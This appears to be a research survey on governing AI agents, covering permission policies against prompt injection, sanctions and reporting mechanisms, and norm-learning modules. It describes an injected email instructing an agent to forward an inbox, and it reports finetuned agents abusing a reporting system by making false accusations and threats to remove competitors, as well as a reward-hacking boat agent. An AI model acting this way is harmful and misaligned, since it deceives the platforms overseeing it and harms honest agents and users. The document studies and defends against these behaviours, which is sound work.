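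Omissions are also likely to be noticed sooner in a list of allowed calls than in a list of forbidden ones. An agent that lacks a call it needs cannot finish its task, whereas a missing prohibition may go unnoticed until an agent does harm. Wang and colleagues found missing prohibitions when they had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from a few examples. Some of its rules against deleting critical system files covered only the files named in the examples.

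The drawback of listing what is allowed is that someone has to know in advance what a task requires. Shi and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the only tool call the agent clearly needs is a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent mail to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service, so the agent now needs more tools. But one of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. This is an indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides commands in material the agent reads. The legitimate need for more permissions and the attacker's request both reach the agent through tool results.

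Progent has a language model write the first policy from the user's request alone, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have planted. After later steps, the model may propose a new policy. A solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic, then checks whether the new policy permits only calls that the old one already permitted. If it does, the change takes effect automatically; otherwise, a person or a rule written in advance must approve it. The agent's permissions therefore cannot grow without approval, even if an attacker has fooled the model that writes the policy. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6 per cent of the updates needed approval.

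Much of this arrangement is still a design-time law. The designer fixes the checking procedure and the condition for approval, and can add permanent rules whose prohibitions no later policy can override. The first policy is also in place before the agent starts the task. The agent gains new options at run time only through approved expansions.

### What the published systems achieve

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated attacks. In AgentDojo, agents do banking, travel booking, messaging and office work while an attacker plants instructions in the output of their tools. Agent Security Bench (ASB) uses similar attacks in ten other settings. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which also wrote the policies.

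Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on two benchmarks, using rules they wrote by hand. In SafeAgentBench, an agent controls a household robot and receives both dangerous and harmless instructions. In RedCode-Exec, a programming agent is told to write and run risky code.

| System and test | Harm without the check | Harm with the check | Ordinary tasks completed | Who wrote the policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
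| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% of attacks succeed | 1.0% | maintained, according to Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o, plus the researchers' rules allowing harmless read-only tools |
| Progent, ASB | 70.3% of attacks succeed | 3.9% | close to the level without the check | GPT-4o |
| AgentSpec, SafeAgentBench | up to 79% of dangerous tasks carried out, depending on the hazard | 0% for all ten hazards | 54.3%, down from 58.6% | the researchers |
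| AgentSpec, RedCode-Exec | 364 risky programs proposed | 31 not flagged | no test | the researchers |

The Progent figures come from tests in which the system approved every request for wider permissions, to imitate a careless user. They therefore measure how well GPT-4o writes policies, without the protection that refusing requests would add. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. The run most relevant to design-time laws had updates switched off, and the policy GPT-4o wrote before the agent began reduced successful attacks from 39.9 to 2.5 per cent.

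These results cover only some kinds of attack. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo tasks in which the attacker steers the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because their check isn't meant to stop such attacks. On ASB, most of the attacks that got through used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. The researchers doubt that a person could tell the two apart without knowing beforehand which tools to trust. Rules they wrote by hand, using extra knowledge of the setting, stopped every attack.

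The check helps stronger models too, though less. Attacks on an agent running Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, succeeded 6.8 per cent of the time without Progent and 0.5 per cent with it. Shi and colleagues also built a group of agents, with one coordinator and six specialists in areas such as banking and travel. One check around the whole group stopped more than 95 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. A shared check made sense because all seven agents worked for the same user. For agents with different owners, the researchers suggest a separate policy for each.

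Wang and colleagues wrote the rules for SafeAgentBench from detailed descriptions of the hazards, which makes the zeros less impressive. Twelve rules covered 250 dangerous cases, and a single rule about pouring liquids covered 96 of them. The test shows that the language can express such rules and that the program applies them reliably, but not how the rules would handle a hazard that nobody had described. The rules that o1 wrote are a better test of that, since it saw only a tenth of the cases as examples. About 96 per cent of what these rules blocked was dangerous, but they caught only 71 per cent of the dangers. The robot also completed about 7 per cent fewer of the harmless tasks with the check than without it.

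The RedCode-Exec counts exclude two kinds of flaw that none of the agent's programs contained. Of the remaining 364 programs, the rules flagged 333, or 91 per cent. Most of the 31 they missed had a weakness that can leak secrets indirectly, for example through the time a calculation takes. The researchers inspected the flagged programs as a user would, judged 58 harmless and let them run. In a system that asks a person about every flagged call, about one alert in six would therefore be a false alarm. The checking takes a few milliseconds, in runs that last between 10 and 25 seconds.

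### A platform that decides which actions exist

These tests add the check to existing tools. *AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an online society in which the platform itself determines what agents can do. Tens of thousands of language-model agents have taken part since it opened to the public in August 2025. They study, work, make goods and trade, and human users can give them goals and orders.

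An agent can carry out an action *u* in state *x* only if the action passes four yes-or-no checks:

*C*phys(*u*, *x*) = *C*inv(*u*, *x*) = *C*market(*u*, *x*) = *C*access(*u*, *x*) = 1

The platform checks actions against the agent's physical condition, its stock of materials, its right to a job or a type of production, and the state of the market. It rejects any action that would leave an agent with negative energy, money or materials, and the agent loses nothing when an action is rejected. The same rules apply when an agent follows a user's order. Free conversation with a user may affect an agent's memory and later conduct, but the platform never treats it as a command.

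Some conditions depend on the whole population. For certain jobs, an agent must rank within a set top fraction of all active agents by education score, so the required score rises as other agents study. As in the hybrid traffic law, the formula stays fixed and only its output changes. A language-model "mayor", not a formula, chooses among the eligible applicants for each job after reading their applications.

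AIvilization is good evidence that a designer can list the actions of open-ended agents when the designer also builds the world they act in. However freely an agent reasons, its plan has to end in actions that the platform recognises. But the four checks test only whether an action is possible. An agent with enough money could buy up most of a material that others need without failing any of them. To forbid that, the designers would have to decide how much buying is too much and then add a check for harm to others.

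The checks also do not ensure that agents can reach their goals, as a law must to be useful in the 1995 sense. Fan and colleagues gave 80 agents four set tasks and had a simulator test each plan against the platform's rules before the agent acted on it. The simulator altered 91 to 100 per cent of the plans, depending on the task. Even so, agents completed only 37 to 74 per cent of the approved actions before something forced a correction or they reached their next planning point. Prices and other shared conditions can change between planning and acting, so a plan that was legal when the agent made it may break the rules by the time the agent acts on it.

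### Whether the rules are too coarse

Defenders of tool-level restrictions argue that a rule about tool calls is blunt only if it is written that way, while critics say such rules are inherently too blunt to tell a good payment from a bad one. One of the rules that o1 produced for the household robot banned pouring altogether, so the robot could not water a plant. The researchers' own rule checks what the robot is about to pour onto and stops it only if the object is not on a list of things that may get wet. The AgentDojo tests also support the defenders. An earlier defence, which removes whole tools that a task does not seem to need, stopped fewer attacks than Progent and completed fewer ordinary tasks because it ignores each call's arguments. A rule can also vary with the task. Sending an email is normal if the user wants to update Alice, but suspicious if the user asked only for a summary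 of unread mail. When no rule can separate the good cases from the bad, the policy can refer the decision to a person.

The reply is convincing for payments, deletions and recipients, where the difference between good and bad shows up in the arguments or in a record the program can check. It is less convincing when the difference lies in the meaning of a text. Shi and colleagues concede that their check does not cover attacks that affect only what the agent writes. The shop's policy can stop the agent from paying a refund, but the agent could still promise the customer one. Even if the shop made every message a tool call, the message would still be free text that the checking program had to interpret. AgentSpec can deal with such cases by having the model re-examine its plan, but the outcome then depends on a language model's judgement again.

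Shi and colleagues also concede that the check cannot stop an attack that stays within the agent's permissions, such as a web page that persuades the agent to choose one allowed product over another. For the same reason, a series of permitted calls can sometimes add up to a forbidden result. The simplest way to install Progent is to route an agent's traffic through it, but this does not cover tools built into the agent. Progent also does not cover agents that work by clicking on a screen, because a click has no named recipient or amount for a rule to test.

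Another difficulty is that a check tests an argument's value but not where the value came from. Shi and colleagues describe CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti and others that addresses this. It works out the agent's steps from the user's request alone, so text the agent reads later cannot redirect it. They say CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design and makes the agent less useful. Their own check needs no such changes.

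The most serious weakness is in the policies themselves. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on people writing correct and complete policies, and that hostile tool results might lead the system to loosen its own limits. Progent's solver partly answers the second objection because it detects every loosening, but this helps only if the approver then refuses. Shi and colleagues tested the worst case by approving every change while attackers tried to manipulate the policy updates, and found only a slight rise in successful attacks. They acknowledge that a user who approves the wrong expansion, or words the original task ambiguously, can still give the agent more permissions than it needs. The solver also does not ensure that policies are complete. It can prove that a new policy permits nothing the old one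 did not, but if the old policy allowed a $100 refund on a $30 order, the new one may too.

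## The case for monitoring and sanctions while agents run

A boundary check works best when one operator controls the tools and the forbidden act is visible in a tool call. Many shared environments meet neither condition. On a social network, agents with hundreds of different owners publish text, and whether a post breaks a rule against deceptive advertising depends on the post's meaning. The platform can state the rule but cannot rewrite the agents, and owners may profit when their agents break it. Researchers who favour sanctions argue that a rule fixed in advance governs such agents only if something detects and penalises violations.

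### The warehouse and the new designer

Brafman and Tennenholtz made this argument in *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* in 1996, when the theory of social laws was new. They imagine a designer who sets traffic rules for the robots in a warehouse and requires them to return every tool to its place. The laws work well until a new designer, whose bosses want better performance, builds a robot that ignores the rules whenever that saves time. It doesn't put its tools back, so other robots fail at their tasks.

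A robot doesn't need much intelligence to exploit a social law, because its designer only has to notice that everyone else obeys it. The predictability that helps obedient agents plan also lets a cheat work out what it can get away with.

Brafman and Tennenholtz propose that the original designer, who still controls some of the robots, program a number of them as punishers. When a punisher detects a violation, it stops cooperating with the violator and tries to minimize the violator's payoff. Nobody can switch this behaviour off, and everyone knows about it. If the expected loss from punishment is large enough, a designer who cares only about his own robot's performance will program it to obey, and the punishers never have to act.

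### What deterrence requires

Brafman and Tennenholtz calculate how many punishers are needed when agents meet repeatedly in random pairs. In each meeting, an agent either keeps or breaks the law, and the table shows that agent's payoff.

| | The other agent keeps the law | The other agent breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the law | 2 | −10 |
| Break the law | 10 | −5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both do worse if both cheat. If everyone obeys, each agent earns 2 per meeting. A cheat earns 10 from an obedient agent, a gain of 8. A punisher that has recognised the cheat breaks the law in return, so the cheat earns −5, a loss of 7 compared with obedience. If punishers make up a share *x* of the agents it may meet, its average gain from cheating is

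8(1 − *x*) − 7*x* = 8 − 15*x*.

This is negative only if *x* is greater than 8/15, so the designer needs more than eight punishers for every seven ordinary obedient agents. The required share is this high because the punishment is weak. If cheating gains an agent *g* and punishment takes away *l*, the share must exceed *g* / (*g* + *l*). If punishment took away 72 instead of 7, the share would only have to exceed one in ten. A platform that can expel an agent and end its earnings may be able to impose a penalty that large.

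The calculation assumes that punishers always recognise a cheat. If they recognise it only half the time and otherwise treat it as obedient, the cheat gains an average of (8 − 7)/2 = 0.5 from each meeting with a punisher, so cheating is worthwhile even if every other agent is a punisher. Brafman and Tennenholtz require punishers that can observe other agents' meetings or receive reports of them, which they note makes the agents more complex and harder to program.

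A designer can also choose a law that makes cheating less tempting. Brafman and Tennenholtz change the game so that two cooperating agents each earn 0 instead of 2. One law tells both agents to cooperate. Another tells the agent in one role to cooperate and the agent in the other role to take advantage of it, which earns them −10 and 10. Agents fill the two roles equally often, so each still averages 0. Under the cooperative law, a cheat gains 10 from every obedient agent it meets. Under the unequal law, it gains only in the losing role, where cheating cuts its loss from 10 to 5. By their condition, more than two-thirds of the other agents must be punishers under the cooperative law, compared with more than one-third under the unequal law. A designer who expects cheating should therefore compare laws by how much a cheat can gain, as well as by how well they work when everyone obeys.

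These results depend on strong assumptions. Violators act alone, so they don't form groups to avoid the punishers. The punishers are reliable and accept a payoff of −5 while they punish. The uncontrolled agents, or their designers, know the punishment policy and calculate expected payoffs correctly.

In the second half of their paper, Brafman and Tennenholtz replace the calculating agent with one that learns by trial and error from its rewards. A "teacher" under the designer's control copies the learner's previous move, so cheating soon brings a bad result. This strategy produced almost complete cooperation in learners that experimented often. With learners that rarely experimented, it did worse than a teacher that was another learner of the same kind.

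### Whether language models respond to a threat

Language-model agents don't reliably calculate payoffs, and they aren't simple learners, so experiments are needed to find out how threats affect them. The evidence is mixed. The related-work survey in *PAVE* (2026) describes an earlier study in which language-model agents managed a shared resource without enforcement. The weaker models took too much and exhausted the resource within a few rounds, while the most capable ones sustained it by reasoning alone.

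That suggests a need for enforcement, at least with weaker models, but giving agents the power to punish may not supply it. In human experiments, people contribute more to a common pool when they can pay to penalise those who hold back. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) repeated such a study with language-model agents of several sizes, and the option to punish lowered contributions slightly at every size. Agents that had contributed more received more punishment. The punishment an agent received in one round had almost no link to the punishment it dealt out in the next, so retaliation does not explain the pattern.

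Agents may also fail to think of accepting a loss to punish another agent. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents discussed and adopted their own rules in 30 runs across three environments. They often proposed penalties, but always ones that the simulation or an overseer would administer. No group proposed that agents punish each other at a loss to themselves, although an automated search for good rules produced this idea.

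Part of the 1996 argument was that punishment would take few resources because agents who know of the threat will never trigger it. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* reports 2026 experiments that bear on this idea. Language-model merchants sold goods on a platform that lowered their reputations in response to complaints. Merchants that invented claims lost reputation and sales, and prompting them to reflect on the loss led them to remove the unsupported claims. Stating the reputation rule in their instructions did not have this effect. If that holds generally, a platform has to carry out its penalties and make sure agents notice them.

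Removing an agent that keeps breaking a platform's rules can protect the other agents even if the penalty deters none of them. The platform must first find the violators, and if it has thousands of agents, it may have to rely on the agents themselves for information.

### Agents that can report one another

In July 2026, Ye and Steinhardt tested such a system in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*. They built three simulated settings in which agents compete for reward and can report each other for breaking norms.

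| Setting | What an agent does each round | Reward | Where the norms come from | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-media marketing | writes a post of up to 200 words for a product | votes from 64 simulated users | Meta's advertising rules | 16, 32 or 64 |
| Chatbot competition | answers the same request as a rival | 1 if more of five simulated users prefer its answer | OpenAI's usage rules | 16, 32 or 64 |
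| Fishery | catches up to 100 fish from a lake that starts with 3,000 | the fish it catches | a United Nations code for fisheries | 4 to 20 |

Each simulation lasts 15 rounds unless the fish run out or fewer than two agents remain. The prompt lists the norms and warns that violations may lead to suspension. Any agent may file a report naming another agent and giving a reason. An agent that the platform removes earns nothing from then on.

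Half of the agents in each population are compliant and half are not. To produce the non-compliant half, Ye and Steinhardt finetuned a language model, continuing its training on a narrow set of 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to marketing, chatbots or fish. They finetuned the compliant half on good advice and secure code. In separate runs, they used prompts to make agents non-compliant. The mildest prompt told the agents to win at all costs, another hinted that they might use the enforcement system to eliminate competitors, and the most explicit told them to do so by filing reports.

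The finetuned agents broke the norms far more often than the compliant ones in all three settings, although they were instructed to follow them. In the marketing setting, for example, they invented product features and customer endorsements. As a check, Ye and Steinhardt had a stronger language model judge a sample of agents from each setting. It found at least one violation by 341 of 896 marketing agents (38 per cent), 548 of 887 chatbots (62 per cent) and 335 of 480 fishing agents (70 per cent). If the samples were half finetuned and half compliant, as the populations were, some of the compliant chatbots and fishing agents must have broken norms too.

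### False reports

The platform's simplest mechanism removes any agent as soon as another reports it. Finetuned agents quickly began using it against their competitors. In the marketing and chatbot settings, their reports were false much more often than those of compliant agents. One marketing agent wrote in its reasoning that it would report Agent 58 because its product seemed to be "a direct competitor to mine". Nobody had trained these agents to abuse a reporting system or suggested it in their prompts.

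As a result, the mechanism removed compliant agents nearly as fast as violators in those two settings. It worked better in the fishery, where the finetuned agents' reports were mostly accurate. According to Ye and Steinhardt, this is because a marketing agent gains when any rival disappears, honest or not, while a fishing agent gains most from the removal of overfishers, who threaten everyone's catch. Agents with the win-at-all-costs prompt did not adapt in this way, and in the fishery they filed so many false reports that most agents were gone within three rounds.

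A second model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, showed the same pattern after the same finetuning. Agents finetuned on 1,000 examples filed no reports, and those finetuned on 20,000 filed more false reports than those finetuned on 10,000. The rate of false reports did not rise with the number of competitors.

Ye and Steinhardt conclude that an enforcement mechanism becomes part of the environment in which agents act. An agent can report others, and doing so affects its own reward. If 16 marketers share 64 votes, each gets four on average. If reports remove ten marketers, the remaining six average more than ten votes each, without writing better posts. An agent trying to increase its votes can discover this strategy even if it has no special interest in the rules.

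### Scoring the accusers

Ye and Steinhardt then compared the simple mechanism with four others. One has a small language model check each report against the accused agent's recent actions, and removes the agent only if the model confirms a violation. Another also removes any agent whose report fails the check, which discourages false reports but punishes an honest mistake as harshly as a deliberate lie.

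The remaining two mechanisms give each agent a reliability score based on its past reports. If the check has confirmed *v* of an agent's reports and rejected *f*, its score is

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*).

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to a running total for the accused agent, and the platform runs a check only when the total reaches 2/3. A single report from a new agent is therefore enough to trigger a check, but a proven liar's report can't trigger one on its own.

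An agent can exploit this formula by mixing true reports with false ones. If it files two true reports for every false one, its score never settles below 2/3. The last mechanism counters this by making each false report count more than the one before. It replaces *f* with 3 × (1 + 2 + … + *f*), so the first false report counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9. The table shows the scores of agents that file one false report for every two true ones.

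| True reports | False reports | Score, simple formula | Score, escalating formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.67 | 0.03 |

To keep its score at 2/3 under the escalating formula, an agent needs 6 true reports to offset one false report, 18 to offset two and 36 to offset three. It can therefore file at most 9 false reports in 300, compared with 100 under the simple formula. Ye and Steinhardt prove that an agent's score eventually falls to zero if it keeps filing any fixed proportion of false reports.

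To measure how well each mechanism separates violators from compliant agents, they tracked the share of each group it had removed over the rounds. They summarized this as a score, where 1 means the mechanism does no better than random removal and higher is better. Each number below is an average over eight runs.

| Mechanism | Marketing, finetuned | Chatbot, finetuned | Fishery, finetuned | Marketing, told to abuse reports | Chatbot, told to abuse reports | Fishery, told to abuse reports |
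|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Check each report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| Reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| Reliability score, escalating | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

The escalating score was the best or second-best mechanism in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of agent. In 8 of the 12, it also needed less checking than the mechanism that checks every report, because the platform ignores reports from agents with low scores. It reduces a lying agent's influence but removes the agent only if others report it for breaking a norm. This makes it slower in some settings but spares honest agents that make mistakes. In the marketing setting with win-at-all-costs prompts, the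 mechanism that removes false reporters removed about as many violators as the escalating score, but about twice as large a share of the compliant agents.

### The same problem one level up

The formulas, the starting score of 2/3 and the factor of 3 are all chosen at design time, like a social law. This is a problem because the best mechanism depends on the agents. In the table, removing false reporters works best by a wide margin when agents have been told to abuse the system, but does worse than random removal among finetuned chatbots. On an open platform, nobody knows in advance which kind of agent will turn up, so Ye and Steinhardt recommend the escalating score, which is rarely the worst choice.

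In the terms of the 1995 model, a reporting system gives each agent a new action, and the designer needs a law for it. That law would prohibit an agent from reporting another that has broken no norm. But to apply it, the platform must know whether the accused broke a norm, which the report was supposed to help determine. The checker that judges whether a post is deceptive must also judge whether the report about it is false, and it can make the same mistake both times.

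This higher-level problem is smaller than the original one, however, because a report, like a tool call, has a fixed form, with a target and a reason. A designer can list what an agent can do with a report and, as with the escalating formula, prove something about the result. The reliability score also doesn't need every check to be correct, because it uses an agent's whole record.

The list is still incomplete, because agents can influence the mechanism in other ways. In rare cases, finetuned agents used private messages to ask others to report a third agent, or threatened competitors with a report. The formula scores agents one at a time, so a group that takes turns filing false reports would lose its influence more slowly than a single liar. An agent could also write the free-text reason attached to a report so that it misleads the language model that checks it. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge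 that they did not test attacks on the checker. Brafman and Tennenholtz avoided all these problems by making the punishers reliable. In their warehouse, a robot can break the rules, but it cannot hide another robot's tool and get the wrong robot punished.

### How far the results carry

The experiments are simulations with simulated users, and 15 rounds is short for a mechanism that relies on agents' records. The agents came from two model families, both from 2025, and the populations contained only two types of agent in equal numbers. On a real platform, violators may be a small minority, and then even a low rate of mistaken removals could remove more honest agents than dishonest ones.

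A language model, GPT-5 mini, decided which agents were violators. It agreed with a stronger judge on 81 to 89 per cent of agents, depending on the setting, and missed between a fifth and a quarter of the violations that the stronger judge found. The stronger judge is also a language model, though the researchers refined its instructions after inspecting its decisions. An agent counts as a violator if it broke a norm at any time in the run. An agent that the platform removes early has fewer chances to break one, so it is more likely to be counted as a compliant agent removed by mistake.

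The scores vary a good deal between runs. When Ye and Steinhardt tested different penalty factors, they reran the escalating mechanism with the original factor of 3, this time over four runs. The score for finetuned marketing agents was 3.40, compared with 2.76 in the table. That gap is larger than the one between the two reliability mechanisms in the same column, so the ranking of mechanisms with similar scores is uncertain. The large differences, such as the simple mechanism's failure in two settings, are more certain.

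The scores also measure which agents the platform removed, so they are evidence that a platform can filter out violators. The 1996 argument is about deterrence, and the scores don't measure whether the prospect of removal made agents behave better.

### Penalties other than removal

Removal is a severe penalty for an agent that may be innocent. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists milder ones, drawing on how governments punish price-fixing. A platform can lower an agent's trust score, so that it wins fewer valuable transactions. It can take away tools or communication channels, restrict the agent to a limited set of partners, or suspend it for a time. Penalties can grow with each offence. Milder penalties do less harm when imposed by mistake, but they also deter less, so by Brafman and Tennenholtz's arithmetic the platform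 needs more punishers. Idowu and colleagues also warn that harsh penalties may make agents too cautious to cooperate legitimately.

A platform could also give accused agents a hearing. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) adopts a three-phase description of accountability: an agent gives an account of its conduct, others question it, and they then judge whether to impose a sanction. In Ye and Steinhardt's mechanisms, the checker reads the accusation and the accused agent's actions, but nobody questions the agent, and it cannot point to mitigating circumstances. A hearing could protect honest agents from false reports, although it would also give dishonest ones another chance to mislead the checker.

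Records of violations can help to repair the law. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a system that penalises some disobedient agents but also logs their conduct as a sign that the rule may need reform. It also penalises trolls, but keeps them out of the reform process. If a refund rule blocks legitimate refunds, for example, the operator could learn this from the agents that try to get around it.

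All of these penalties work only if the platform can recognise an agent it has punished. Idowu and colleagues point out that an owner can copy an agent, change it slightly and deploy it again at almost no cost. Under the escalating formula, an agent with three false reports and no true ones has a score of about 0.1. If its owner registers it again under another name, its score goes back to 2/3. Expulsion has the same weakness, because a cheat who can return loses only the price of a new account. A platform that relies on sanctions therefore needs a rule about who may join, such as requiring a verified owner for every agent, and has to enforce it at registration, before there is any conduct to report.

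## The case for agents that learn norms

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, the agents' prompts listed every norm they could be suspended for breaking. Most human groups don't publish such a list. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a new care home worker who has to find out where to walk without disturbing residents, when to change the television channel and how people queue for snacks. Nobody has written these norms down, so the newcomer learns them by watching others and noticing disapproval.

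Gillian Hadfield, a professor of government and of computer science at Johns Hopkins University, thinks AI agents will need the same ability. She and her co-authors, who did most of the research covered in this section, call it normative competence, which they define as the ability to work out from a group's conduct which behaviour it enforces, and to comply. They think no designer can write a sufficient list of rules in advance, so an agent has to learn the rules from the group while it runs.

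### Why a list falls short

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, explain why norms are hard to list. Norms are dense, because a group classes almost everything its members do as acceptable or not. They differ from group to group and can shift within a single series of meetings. People seldom state them in full, and enforcement rarely shows which rule someone has broken. Group members fall silent, avoid the offender or stop cooperating, and online communities often remove posts without giving a reason.

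Many norms are also arbitrary. Researchers in this field use the term "silly rules" for norms such as dress codes and greeting rituals, which have no direct effect on anyone's welfare but which groups enforce as seriously as other rules. An agent can't derive these rules from general principles. Even if it reasons well about harm, it may not discover that a group ignores any message without a greeting.

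Hadfield (2025) concludes in *Alignment is social* that static documents such as constitutions are not enough, and that AI systems should adapt as a society's norms change. In *Community Perspective*, a profile by the research funder Schmidt Sciences, she says, "Human values are not ground truth, they are the equilibrium." An equilibrium here is a pattern of conduct that lasts because each member of a group expects the others to follow and enforce it. If she is right, a designer who writes down a group's norms records them only as they were at that time.

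### The argument from incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that a designer can't close the gaps in a list of rules by making it longer and updating it often. They start from the economics of contracts. Economists have long accepted that people can't write an ideal contract, which would specify the reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Even a farmer's promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which seems complete, omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

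Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to reward functions, the formulas that score an AI system's behaviour during training. In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system scored highly by circling around the point-earning targets without finishing the race. They call such errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Their reasons apply equally to a social law, and the shop's rules for refunds, discussed earlier, provide examples:

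| Why the terms leave a gap | Contract for peas | The shop's refund law |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the case | a hurricane | a refund of −$20 |
| Another clause would cost more than it is worth | every kind of damage to a pea | every kind of fault in a product |
| Nobody can verify the condition | whether the farmer took enough care | whether the customer is telling the truth |
| The drafters expect to know more later | next season's price | a limit to revise after the first month |
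| The drafters leave the case to someone else | a court decides whether the peas were fit to eat | a supervisor decides on refunds over $100 |

The first three gaps are limitations, but the last two are sensible choices, since a rule written with little information can be worse than no rule.

Contracts work despite their gaps because human societies fill them. A court reads in the terms that the parties would have taken for granted, and a farmer knows by custom that nobody pays for rotten peas. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can likewise use the surrounding culture and law to fill the gaps in an instruction.

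The argument shows that written rules for an open-ended agent will have gaps, but not that agents must fill them by inference. Progent's default refusal and the shop's referral of hard cases to a supervisor already fill gaps at design time, though they leave some work undone or for people to do. The case for learning norms is therefore strongest in settings such as conversation in an unfamiliar group, where gaps are so common that an agent that stopped at each one would be useless. It is weaker for tasks such as paying refunds, where gaps are less common.

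### What a normative module does

A normative module is a separate component that infers a group's norms from events in the group and adjusts the agent's behaviour to fit them. Sarkar, Muresanu and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Normative Modules*. They built a simulated farming village where named chieftains announce each day which of five fruits everyone should pick. They programmed the other villagers to obey the same chieftain and criticise anyone who doesn't. A newcomer, driven by a language model and told only to "be a good citizen", has to find out which chieftain the villagers obey.

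Before the newcomer picks a fruit, its module queries the language model about whether the villagers and each chieftain would criticise each option. The module also keeps a weight for every chieftain and lowers it whenever his word fails to predict what the villagers criticise. If the module halved the weight at each failure, the weight of a chieftain whom everyone ignored would fall from 1 to 1/8 after three failures, while the weight of the one they obeyed would stay at 1. The newcomer then favours the choice least likely to draw criticism.

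With the module, at least 90 per cent of the newcomer's harvest followed the right chieftain in every version of the village. Without it, the newcomer often failed to settle on the right fruit, especially when there were few villagers to criticise it. But this is an easy test, because the chieftains announce their rules aloud and the villagers say what they are criticising.

### Learning the rule of a debate

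Wynn and colleagues removed both kinds of help. In their experiments, three language-model agents discuss 50 difficult multiple-choice questions over three rounds per question. Two are established members who know a hidden norm, and the third is a newcomer. If the newcomer's message satisfies the norm, the members share their reasoning, which improves the newcomer's answers. Otherwise they reply only "No response." The newcomer only watches at first, then takes part more and more often.

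The 48 norms are arbitrary so that an agent could not know them from training. Some require a symbol, such as a check mark, or a length, such as fewer than 30 words. Others use invented words, requiring a message to begin with "gramblix" or to use "drendal" in place of "and".

The baseline newcomer had a record of its last ten debates in its prompt and nothing else to help it. It largely failed to follow the norms, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30 per cent. The researchers then added a module that edits each message before the newcomer sends it. They tried four designs:

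- **Direct Edit** rewrites the message to match the style of past conversations between members, without stating a rule.
- **Infer + Edit** first produces a description of the norm from those conversations, then edits the message to fit the description.
- **Contrastive** also uses the newcomer's rejected messages and looks for what separates them from the accepted ones.
- **Theory of Mind** keeps a running guess at the norm, along with estimates of what each member believes the norm to be and how strongly that member enforces it.

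All four did better than memory alone, but the results varied widely. Direct Edit, the simplest, was the most reliable, and its messages followed the norm about 61 per cent of the time. Infer + Edit reached 63 per cent with Google's Gemma 4 31B as the model inside the module, 12 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano and 6 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. Over all designs, the averages for the three models were 69, 35 and 36 per cent. The kind of norm mattered as much:

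| What the norm requires | Example | Average rate of following |
|---|---|---|
| a small local addition | include a check mark | 61% |
| an invented word, or a fixed opening or ending | begin with "gramblix" | about 45% |
| a minimum number of uses | "correct" at least twice | 42% |
| control over the whole message | fewer than 30 words | 32% |
| an invented word in place of a real one | "drendal" for "and" | 30% |
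| an exact count | "true" exactly twice | 17% |

These levels are approximate. Wynn and colleagues report an average of 79 per cent for the check-mark norm in their analysis, but 55 per cent in their list of results for individual norms. That list also includes 23 norms that are not among the 48.

A low compliance rate can mean that the module failed to infer the norm or that it failed to apply it. Counting words exactly is hard for a language model even when it knows the rule. Other failures are harder to explain. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit followed the "gramblix" rule 62 per cent of the time and an otherwise identical rule with the word "zorbax" less than 2 per cent of the time. The Contrastive design with the same model scored 79 per cent for a star symbol and zero for a star emoji. Its editing prompt may be the cause, since it specifies plain text "with no special characters".

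### Copying the wrong things

The most important experiment on normative competence gave individual group members habits that the group did not enforce. The norm might be to include a smiley face, while one member writes in lower case and another likes exclamation marks. A competent newcomer would adopt the smiley face and ignore the other habits.

Modules that followed the true norm better also copied more of the irrelevant habits, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. In one run, the norm was to include a lightning symbol. The module identified it, but its description of the rule also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The Contrastive and Theory of Mind designs, which take account of refusals, copied the habits somewhat less.

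Wynn and colleagues then gave copying a downside. They capped the newcomer's messages at 200 words, told both the newcomer and the module about the limit, and gave the members long-winded habits, such as opening every answer with a sonnet. Human children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside, but the modules kept copying, which left the newcomer too few words for the answer and the norm. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half.

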